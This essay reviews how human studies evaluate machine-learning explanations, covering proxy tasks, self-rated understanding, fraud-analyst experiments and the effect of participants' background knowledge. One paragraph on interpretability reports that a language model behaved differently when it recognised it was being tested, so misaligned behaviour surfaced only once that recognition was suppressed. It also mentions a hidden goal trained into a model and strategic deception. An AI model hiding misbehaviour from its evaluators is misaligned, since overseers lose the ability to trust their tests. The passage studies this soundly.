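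Ratings and performance can also improve together. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 30 laypeople use two chatbots to answer questions about the same diabetes model. One chatbot often lost track of the conversation. Participants were 59.0% accurate with that chatbot and 92.1% accurate with the other, excluding questions they marked as unanswerable. They also rated the second chatbot's replies easier to understand (4.57 out of 5, compared with 3.60), and 80% preferred it. But the study is better evidence about usability than about felt understanding, because participants rated the chatbots rather than their own understanding of the model, and they could look up many of the answers by asking.

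### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They found that people lowered their ratings of their own knowledge after trying to explain a device or natural phenomenon. One suspected cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. Feature attribution could easily encourage this assumption, because it names the parts and gives each a number.

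Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in a lending task. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. Coloured cells showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk, as calculated by SHAP, a common feature attribution method. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

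Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online. They explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding on the seven-point scale described above.

| When people rated themselves | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
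| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants scored an average of 2.85 out of 8 with a moderator and 2.66 alone, compared with 1.86 for guessing. So they had learned something, but less than they thought. One participant, thinking aloud, concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and overlooked another feature that also mattered.

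In the table, answering the prediction questions did not significantly lower people's ratings of their own understanding in either group. Writing an explanation did, but only with a moderator present, and seeing the results did in both groups. These ratings suggest something narrower than Rong and colleagues' summary of the study, which is that people rate their understanding lower once they have to apply it. People can apparently make a series of wrong predictions without noticing. The timing of the questionnaire also matters a good deal, since the same 107 people would have averaged 4.75 before the test and 3.64 after seeing their results.

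The size of the illusion is less certain. No comparison group rated itself repeatedly without taking the test, and some of the final drop may have been disappointment at a low mark. The test was also demanding, since six questions required participants to place the predicted risk in the correct 20-point band, which someone could get wrong despite knowing which features mattered most. Participants' answers were on average just over one band off.

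Overrating oneself is also a different problem from the weak correlations that Baer and colleagues found. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) defines the illusion as the gap between people's rating of their ability to explain something and their later rating of the explanation they gave. A questionnaire could still identify who understood most if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, but not if ratings were unrelated to performance.

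### Matching the measure to the job

A person may predict a model well without being able to state its rule, and may feel sure of both the predictions and the rule while being wrong. No single score is enough to measure understanding, so researchers should choose a task based on what people will have to do with the explanation.

If loan officers need to anticipate the model's recommendations, forward simulation is a reasonable test. If they have to justify decisions to applicants, the study should also ask participants to describe the model's rule in their own words. To score those descriptions, the researcher has to know the right answer, as with feature importance queries. If officers must decide when to overrule the model, asking participants how confident they are in each prediction helps, as Chromik and colleagues did. The researcher can then check whether people are more confident when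 they are right, which isn't possible with an overall rating.

Reporting these results separately is safer than averaging them. Rong and colleagues recommend collecting both self-reports and observed behaviour because the two often correlate weakly, and they cite Hase and Bansal's study as an example. Trust and preference ratings are a problem too, because participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments favoured different explanations depending on the task.

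It is still useful to ask people how they feel about an explanation, because their feelings may affect whether they look at it at all. Participants in a study are paid to read explanations, but a loan officer with a full queue can ignore them. Rong and colleagues draw on a theory of motivation in which people weigh how enjoyable, important and useful an activity is against the effort it takes. The interactive displays in Cheng and colleagues' study raised quiz scores the most, but people spent five to seven minutes longer on them than the control group spent on its list. Few loan officers would spend that much extra time on a display they disliked.

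There is little direct evidence for this argument. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first later used its explanations less than people who saw its strengths first. That experiment concerns first impressions of the system. Felt understanding could instead reduce the use of explanations, because an officer who thinks they already understand the model has little reason to look again. In Chromik and colleagues' study, people working alone spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 for those with a moderator, and were more confident in their predictions despite scoring slightly lower. The two groups came from different places, so this is weak evidence about cause. A better test would make the explanation optional and compare how often people who rate their understanding high or low open it.

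## First criterion: a close connection to the real task

Rong and colleagues' first criterion is that a good proxy task has close connections to the real world. This criterion doesn't specify what has to be close. Laypeople who predict a lending model's output may see real loan applications, but a bank's loan officers don't have to predict the model's recommendation because it is already on their screens.

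For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a proxy task should keep the essence of the real task. A researcher can drop details as long as an explanation still has to meet the same demands. Doshi-Velez and Kim had only hypotheses about what has to remain, but these are specific enough to turn into questions about a particular task.

### Features that a researcher can check

Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected that jobs in unrelated fields can call for similar explanations. Preventing medical errors at a bedside and finding abusive posts on social media both involve judging one case at a time, with little time for each. A scientist with a large biological dataset wants general patterns and may have days to find them. If Doshi-Velez and Kim are right, content moderation could be a better proxy for the bedside task than a medical task in which people have plenty of time to study a whole dataset.

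They proposed four properties that might make jobs alike in this way: whether people need to understand the whole model or a single decision, how long they have, how much they know about the job, and what the formal statement of the problem leaves out. They argued that people need explanations because nobody can write down everything that matters. A bank may want its lending to be fair without being able to define fairness for a computer. Or it may train a model to predict repayment when it also cares about keeping customers. An officer who looks for unfair refusals needs different things from an explanation than one who looks for missing information. In a proxy task with a complete set of facts and a single right answer, neither officer would have much to find.

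Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) give a second list in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. They argue that to show an explanation is useful in practice, a study needs the real task (including a measure of success that reflects the organisation's goals), real data, real users and a sound basis for inference.

A realistic study can still fail if its design doesn't support sound conclusions. In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from recordings of past surgeries. Seeing a model's predictions and explanations together helped them, but nobody saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

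The table turns the two lists into questions, with plausible answers for the loan officer.

| Feature | Question about the real job | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Do people need to understand one decision or the whole model? | One application at a time |
| Unspecified part | What is the person there to add? | Judgments of fairness, facts missing from the form |
| Time | How long do they have? | Minutes per application |
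| Expertise | What do they already know? | A good deal about lending |
| Options | What can they decide? | Approve, refuse or ask for more documents |
| Measure of success | What does each kind of mistake cost? | A default costs more than a lost customer |
| Data | How common is each kind of case? | Most applicants would repay |
| Comparison | What would they see without the explanation? | The model's recommendation alone |

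A proxy task differs from the real job in at least one row of the table. How many rows need to match depends on the claim, since Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to fit the type of evaluation to their claim. A researcher who claims that people understand rules faster than weights under time pressure mainly has to get the time limit right, while one who claims that an explanation improves lending needs a task that matches the job in most rows.

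### What people want from an explanation depends on its use

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers who owned financial assets. Both groups rated on a five-point scale how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for different uses. These are the combined averages for five of the qualities and three of the uses.

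| Quality of the explanation | Supporting a decision | Learning about a subject | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Conveys how certain the model is | 4.31 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.34 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Consistent across similar cases | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |

These ratings suggest that a compliance officer auditing a lending model would want a faithful and complete explanation, even if it was hard to read. A loan officer deciding a case would care more about how certain the model's prediction is and would not need a complete explanation.

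Forward simulation is a poor test of that last need. People who take advice from an AI have to know when it is likely to be wrong, but a person who correctly predicts the model's output gets the same score whether the model was confident or nearly undecided. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether the model's prediction is uncertain. That task would be about as easy to run and closer to what a loan officer needs.

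Each expert rated the qualities for one of five applications, which included loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. Their ratings varied with what the explanation would be used for, but not detectably with the application. If this result holds up, researchers could change the subject of a task as long as they kept its purpose. But the survey had only 35 experts, about seven per application, so it could easily have missed a difference. It also collected opinions about explanations in general, and none of the experts used an explanation to do a job.

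### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two experiments at one online retailer give a better idea of how much closeness to the real task matters. The retailer's model gives each payment a fraud score. Software approves the low-risk payments and rejects the high-risk ones, and human analysts review those in between, where the model is least certain.

In the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts approved or rejected past transactions whose true status was known. The researchers selected the transactions so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data (200 transactions), then also the model's score (another 200), and finally an explanation as well. The explanations came from three feature attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (which works only on models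 built from decision trees), with 300 transactions for each method. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate transactions rejected | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
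| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were faster but less accurate when they saw the score, and much of the lost accuracy returned when explanations were added. The evidence that the explanations helped is weak, because Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Both the 2022 version of the follow-up and the 2024 conference paper wrongly describe it as significant. The drop in accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0% had a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10.

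Part of that drop seems to come from a difference between the samples. The published rates imply that about 46% of the data-only transactions were fraudulent, compared with 53% of those with a score. Because the analysts approved most transactions, more fraud meant more mistakes. If exactly half the transactions in each stage had been fraudulent, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 60.1% with data only and 52.7% with a score.

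Four of the original researchers then joined Amarasinghe and colleagues for a second experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They made several changes to bring the task closer to the job:

- Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the actual rate in the data.
- Analysts could escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the timestamp.
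- Each condition had 500 transactions.
- The main measures of success were money and time.

### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy treats a $10 mistake like a $1,000 mistake, and a missed fraud like a rejected customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of legitimate transactions rejected + α × value of fraudulent transactions approved] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all legitimate transactions]

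Here λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of the current purchase, which the researchers set at 3. After a wrongful rejection, β is the chance of losing the sale (0.5) and δ is the chance of losing the customer for good (0.1). α is the cost of approving a fraud, including the lost goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers list α as −3 because it is a loss, but it must be +3 in this formula; otherwise, approving fraud would reduce the regret.

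With these values, rejecting a legitimate transaction costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value, and approving a legitimate one brings in 4 times its value. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, review the same five invented transactions:

| Transaction | Value | Ana's decision | Ana's loss | Ben's decision | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | $40 | Approve | – | Approve | – |
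| Legitimate | $60 | Reject | $48 | Approve | – |
| Legitimate | $100 | Approve | – | Approve | – |
| Legitimate | $200 | Approve | – | Approve | – |
| Fraudulent | $100 | Reject | – | Approve | $300 |

The possible revenue is 4 × $400 = $1,600. Ana and Ben are both 80% accurate, but Ana's PDR is 48 ÷ 1,600 = 3% and Ben's is 300 ÷ 1,600 = 18.75%. If Ben had escalated the fraudulent transaction, his PDR would have been zero, because the researchers assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly. The researchers would have added ten minutes to his decision time instead.

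### What changed in the second experiment

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
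| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate (p = 0.03) as well as faster. Adding explanations did not detectably improve accuracy, PDR or escalations over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 14 to 16 seconds per decision. The analysts did about as well with fake explanations as with real ones.

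Judging by the analysts' own ratings, the real explanations would have seemed to help. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. They could also tell that the fake explanations were poor, and they rated the information they had much lower when given them, but their results were no worse.

LIME's results show why the choice of measure matters. It had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, although both differences could be chance. An analyst who approved every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. But if fraudulent and legitimate transactions were worth the same on average, that analyst's PDR would have been about 13%, worse than any in the table.

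The time results depend partly on the assumed penalty of ten minutes per escalation. The penalty accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save, because analysts with the score escalated less often. It matters less for the explanations, since SHAP and TreeInterpreter would still have added about ten seconds without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other values for all their assumptions and found no significant difference in PDR under any combination. But PDR doesn't include the time penalty, so this check doesn't test the time results.

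### Why the conclusion changed

Both experiments used professionals, real transactions and the retailer's own model. In the first, the score seemed to do harm that explanations partly offset. In the second, the score seemed helpful and explanations seemed useless.

The fraud rate explains some of this, even if the analysts' behavior didn't change. If they had made errors at the same rates as in the first experiment, but with 15% fraud, they would have been 77.0% accurate with data only and between 78.1% and 80.5% accurate with explanations. Explanations would have gone from slightly worse than data alone to slightly better, because analysts with explanations rejected fewer legitimate transactions and most transactions were now legitimate.

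The same arithmetic gives only 72.1% for the score alone, far below the analysts' 82.2%, so the analysts must have used the score differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse on a sample that is half fraud. The option to escalate, the analysts' extra practice and chance in the smaller first experiment may also have contributed. The researchers changed all these things at once, so it's impossible to tell from the two experiments which mattered most.

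The results reversed on accuracy too, so the new measure of success can't explain the reversal. But the score does look less helpful under that measure. Analysts caught about the same share of fraud with the score as without it, and their accuracy rose mainly because they rejected fewer legitimate customers. Those rejections cost the merchant relatively little, so PDR fell by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

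These features are easy to copy in a proxy task. A researcher who can't recruit fraud analysts can still use a realistic fraud rate, let participants escalate cases, and measure the cost of each mistake.

### What three analysts can and cannot show

The three analysts were the retailer's entire in-house team for this work. With so few people, Amarasinghe and colleagues could randomise only the transactions, and everyone went through the stages in the same order. Any improvement from practice therefore looks like an effect of the score. The analysts saw SHAP explanations first and fake ones last, and the researchers suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the fake ones. The comparison between real and fake explanations is therefore less reliable than it appears in the table.

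The 3,500 decisions are good evidence about these three analysts but much weaker evidence about fraud analysts in general. In interviews, the three described different habits. One looked more closely at the kinds of explanation that had consistently made sense, another stopped using the kinds that hadn't and worked faster as a result, and the third carefully checked explanations against the data. (Forward simulation leaves less room for such differences, because it pushes people to attend to the explanation.) A team with more analysts like the third might have slowed down more. The researchers adjusted for differences between the three in their statistical models, but that can't show how a fourth analyst would have behaved.

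The lack of a significant difference in PDR also does not show that the explanations made no difference. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, and a few expensive ones can change the result substantially. The researchers calculated the experiment's statistical power for decision time but not for PDR.

Even this experiment differed somewhat from the real job. One analyst found it much less stressful because there were fewer transactions to review. At work, analysts also receive regular feedback on their mistakes, and managers change priorities at busy times such as Black Friday. With months of feedback, analysts might learn to use explanations that did not help them in the experiment.

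### The same question in research on language models

Researchers who study how language models work internally disagree about how closely to tie their work to real goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges methods by proxy tasks linked to a safety goal. In the team's view, a proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince you that you were closer to the goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can sometimes interpret. Researchers found designs that reproduced the activity with less error, but nobody could say how much a given reduction in error helped. The team learned more by trying the components on tasks. For example, they expected classifiers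 built from the components to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

These tasks test whether a method is useful, which is not always the same as testing whether a person understands the model. In Nanda's main example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then altered its internal activity to suppress that recognition, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Other tasks do test understanding. For instance, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers try to find it.

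The main objection is that this approach undervalues understanding whose use nobody can foresee. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the aim of understanding networks fully, partly because it makes it easier to find out what is really going on inside them. In a comment on Nanda's post, Richard Ngo points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected work and wants some researchers to pursue it, but thinks too many already do. He also lets exploratory researchers choose a task after they have found something. This answers part of Ngo's objection, but they must still find a use fairly soon. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly agrees with Nanda, raises the more practical problem of how researchers would notice that a task no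 longer reflects the goal. Nanda gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. He recommends that researchers keep looking for such gaps and try their methods on different data. The fraud researchers did something similar when they made their task more realistic and checked whether their first conclusion still held.

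## Second criterion: some background knowledge, but not too much

The retailer's fraud analysts were experts, while most participants in proxy tasks are not. Under Rong and colleagues' second criterion, the ideal participant falls between the two, with some background knowledge of the task but not enough to bias their judgment or performance. They don't say how much is too much, and that depends on what the task is meant to measure.

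### How knowledge gets in the way

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gets 80 out of 100 right. In a forward simulation task, one participant ignores the explanations and judges every review correctly. Their answers match the model's on the 80 reviews it got right and on none of the 20 it got wrong, so they score 80% without knowing anything about the model. A second participant can't read the language the reviews are written in, but has learned from the explanations to predict 75% of the model's outputs, whether those outputs are right or wrong. The second participant scores lower despite understanding the model better.

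A control group removes part of the problem, because its members know the subject just as well. But explanations could then raise experts' scores only on the 20 errors, where they have to give an answer they know to be false. People who are already sure of the answer also have little reason to read the explanation, and if they don't read it, the study will find no effect even if the explanation was good.

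Too little knowledge causes a different problem. Someone who doesn't know whether a debt of 45% of income is high can't tell whether it is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. They can repeat the reason, and perhaps use it to predict the next refusal, but they can't use it to notice when the model is wrong.

### Why catching errors takes knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, worked out when this kind of ignorance matters. They separate three things that a person may or may not understand:

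- The task boundary divides cases by their true answers, such as applicants who would repay from applicants who would default.
- The model boundary divides cases by the model's answers, such as applicants it would approve from applicants it would refuse.
- Model error covers the cases that fall between the two boundaries, where the model is wrong.

They reviewed 32 papers with human studies and knew of no behavioural measure of understanding that didn't relate to the task boundary, the model boundary or the model's errors. Forward simulation, for example, tests whether people know the model boundary. A loan officer mostly cares about the task boundary, and a rejected applicant may care more about the model's errors.

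Chen and colleagues note that common explanation methods work from the model alone. Because the prediction and the explanation come from the same model, an explanation can help participants work out a prediction they can't see, even if they know nothing about the subject. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters with the sports category.

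In most real uses, however, people can see the prediction and want to know whether it is right. The explanation contains no information about the true answer that the model didn't already have, and the argument assumes that the model's prediction is the best it can do with that information. So a person and a model can make better decisions together than the model would alone only if the person contributes some knowledge. The alien has no idea what sports are, so it can't tell whether "basketball" is a good reason to put an article in that category.

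At the other extreme, people who already know the right answer, as most people do when they look at a photograph of a cat, don't need the explanation either, because they can catch an error by comparing the model's answer with their own. Explanations can therefore help people catch errors in individual cases mainly when those people don't know the answer but know something about what a good reason looks like. This is the best argument for Rong and colleagues' criterion, although it doesn't apply to forward simulation, which the alien could do perfectly well.

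Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of useful knowledge. People may know which features are relevant, for example that a defendant's race should play no part in predicting whether they will reoffend. They may also know how a feature should affect the result, and become suspicious if a model treats more education as a sign of higher risk. An explanation can sometimes also teach people something new. In one set of reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" helped a model to identify fakes. A reader could work out from this that people who invent reviews tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood.

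Chen and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that explanations can't help people with no knowledge of the subject recognise errors at all. An explanation may show that the reasons for and against a loan almost cancelled out, and models usually make more mistakes on close calls. A loan officer who knew nothing about lending could pass those applications to a colleague. Working alone, the officer still couldn't improve on the model's answers, so the conclusion about decisions holds.

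### The same task with and without familiar names

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they hid the names of the features to keep people from using their background knowledge. They asked 242 online participants whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile was invented and gave only an age and a level of education. Participants also saw an invented model's prediction, with one of the two features highlighted as the more important. The features had their normal names for 136 participants, while the other 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B".

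People who saw the anonymous features agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the normal names (p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people without intuitions about a task tend to rely on the AI.

The details suggest a narrower conclusion. Every profile was high on one feature and low on the other, with either a master's degree and an age of 23 to 26 or a middle-school education and an age of 46 to 49. Half the predictions fitted the common belief that education matters more than age, and half contradicted it. The table shows how often participants agreed with each kind of prediction, for the 70 who said beforehand that education matters more and that income rises with both features.

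| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Age | 25.0% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows have the same predictions, so the 7.1-point difference between them is the effect of the explanation (p = 0.017). The prediction made a difference of more than 60 points. People mostly answered from what they already believed about education, and the explanation changed their answers only slightly.

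The overall figure of 54.3% therefore depends heavily on how often the researchers made the model contradict common sense. If the model had fitted common sense in 90% of cases, and these 70 people had kept agreeing at the same rates with each kind of prediction, they would have agreed with it about 81% of the time, well above the anonymous group's 70.6%. The two groups would have agreed equally often if the model had fitted common sense in about 74% of cases. So the experiment shows that people use their knowledge to accept or reject predictions, but not that people without it always agree more. It also can't show whether the knowledge improved decisions, since the invented profiles had no true incomes.

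### Reoffending and forests

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether an area's main trees were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending.

Each person worked through 32 cases. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. A control group saw no explanations, and the other groups each saw one of four types: feature importance, feature contribution, similar cases or counterfactuals. Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it when, and only when, it deserved trust.

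On the forest task, many of the explanations provided none of the three benefits. On the reoffending task, feature contribution provided more of them than the other types. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that counterfactuals did not seem to improve people's trust in this sense even on the reoffending task, although researchers often consider them close to how humans explain decisions. In a longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Wang and Yin reported three experiments and added a more complex type of model. Feature contribution again did better on the familiar subject.

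Chen and colleagues' argument would predict this result, but the result is weak evidence that knowledge made the difference. The two tasks also had different data and different models, and a defendant's record may simply be easier to read than measurements of a forest. Wang and Yin also relied on how much people thought they knew, and many people have opinions about crime that may be wrong. Researchers choosing a proxy task can more safely conclude that an explanation that fails on an unfamiliar subject may still work on a familiar one.

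### Teaching people to be experts

Researchers can also study the effect of knowledge by teaching it to some participants and not others. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. They taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females by the black spots on their hindwings. A second task used chest X-rays, which only the doctors knew how to read.

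For each image, participants saw a heatmap of the regions that a model had supposedly used, along with a score for how faithful this explanation was to the model. They then rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers invented the models and drew the heatmaps so that each heatmap clearly highlighted either a sensible region or an irrelevant one. The faithfulness scores were either very high or very low. The table shows how much each property raised the average rating.

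| Participants | Sensible heatmap | High faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors judging X-rays | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Students judging X-rays | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Students taught about the butterflies | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Doctors not taught about the butterflies | +0.1 | +0.6 |

People who knew the subject judged the explanation by whether it matched what they knew. The doctors gave higher ratings when the heatmap looked sensible, even when the score indicated that it misrepresented the model. Similarly, a loan officer might accept an explanation that cites missing credit history, because that is a good reason to refuse a loan, even though the model actually used the applicant's postcode.

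Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness, but only one of the four comparisons behind this was statistically significant, and the students gave faithfulness little weight when they judged X-rays. The finding about experts is stronger. A short lesson about butterflies was enough to make students behave much like doctors. Future studies could choose at random who gets the lesson. Any difference between those who got it and those who didn't would then come from the knowledge itself, not from other ways in which doctors and students differ.

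### Animals that nobody has seen before

To remove prior knowledge, researchers can invent the subject, which is why Baer and colleagues used random line charts. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did the same for images with a program called Two4Two, which draws two kinds of abstract animal made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has them moved outwards. People can learn the difference in a few minutes.

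The researchers also made other features useful for telling the animals apart. Among animals whose legs were in an ambiguous position, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks varied with the position of the legs. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to its type. Because Sixt and colleagues could redraw any animal with a single feature changed, they could measure what the network had learned. Changing the legs flipped its prediction 41.7% of the time, and changing the colour flipped it 7.1% of the time. Changing the background flipped it 2.6% of the time, but in no consistent direction.

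Participants had to say whether each of five features was relevant to the network, which is a feature importance query with a known answer. One group saw a simple baseline of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by how confidently the network classified each one as a Peeky or a Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's answer changed. A third saw concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network, shown as highlighted regions of example pictures. These are the shares of correct answers from the 192 people in the final analysis.

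| Feature | Relevant? | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures (p = 0.44). They helped people find the colour bias, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took that as a sign that the background mattered. People who saw concepts did worse than chance, so the explanations probably misled them.

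With familiar animals, it would have been hard to tell how much of this came from the explanations. Because the data was invented, participants knew nothing about Peekies, but some still had ideas about how a classifier ought to work. They thought a relevant feature would have to fit every picture, and most of them missed the colour bias.

Participants also had difficulty learning the task in minutes. They had to have an academic degree, watch three tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests. In the main study, Sixt and colleagues replaced 145 people who failed a test twice, skipped a video, ran out of time or withdrew. They then excluded another 48 of the 240 who finished, mostly because their written answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task. Nine of the 48 were from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the excluded people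 would have scored badly, the comparison makes the explanations look more helpful than they were.

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does poorly on Two4Two would probably do poorly on natural images in which features also overlap. That seems reasonable for methods that highlight regions, because a highlighted patch can't show whether its colour or its shape matters. The argument is less convincing for concept-based explanations in general, since these are supposed to use ideas that people already have. Someone may recognise a highlighted wheel but have no word for a patch of an invented animal, in which case the task removes the knowledge that the explanation relies on.

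### Hidden labels and extra errors

Researchers can also use real images but hide the information that lets people answer from memory. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants saw one photograph with four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues left out labels such as "cat" and "horse" because people could have used them to answer while ignoring the explanations. They also used photographs of bird species that few non-experts can tell apart.

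With GradCAM, a common type of heatmap, people picked the correct bird 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. If the researchers had reported only a single average, it would have been about 62% for a model that is right 80% of the time. That would have hidden that the heatmaps were almost useless in the cases where people most need help. In a separate task that showed one GradCAM explanation at a time, people believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

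Because the labels were hidden, a control group without explanations would have had no basis for answering, so Kim and colleagues compared people's performance with chance. The 71.2% result therefore shows that the heatmaps contained some useful information, but not how much they would help someone who can see the model's answer and knows a little about birds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is still far from real use and that an ideal test would involve experts such as birdwatchers.

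The remaining remedy is to balance the items, as Hase and Bansal did, so that the model is wrong on half of them. The film expert then drops to 50%, while the participant who had learned to predict the model stays at 75%. The correction also works for people who know the subject less well. Suppose a participant gives the true answer with probability h, the model does so with probability m, there are two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will then agree with this probability:

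agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

When m is 0.5, agreement is 50% for any h, so knowing the subject no longer helps. This doesn't hold if people and the model tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which would raise agreement above 50% even if people had learned nothing about the model.

Participants who find out that the model is wrong half the time may also start to distrust it, and the experiments with fraud analysts suggest that unrealistic rates can change how people behave. Researchers can estimate the score to expect in practice by weighting accuracy on the model's correct and incorrect outputs by how often each occurs, but this doesn't correct for any change in behaviour.

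### Matching knowledge to the question

These remedies make it easier to see what the explanation contributes, but they also make the task less like real use. A loan officer sees named features rather than "feature A", and may have twenty years of lending experience. Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe how people decide when to override an AI by weighing its information against their own intuition, which may come from knowledge of the subject or experience with the task. A study that removes that intuition can't measure how well people do this. The doctors' preference for sensible heatmaps would count as a bias to avoid under Rong and colleagues' criterion, but anyone who plans to give heatmaps to doctors needs to know about it.

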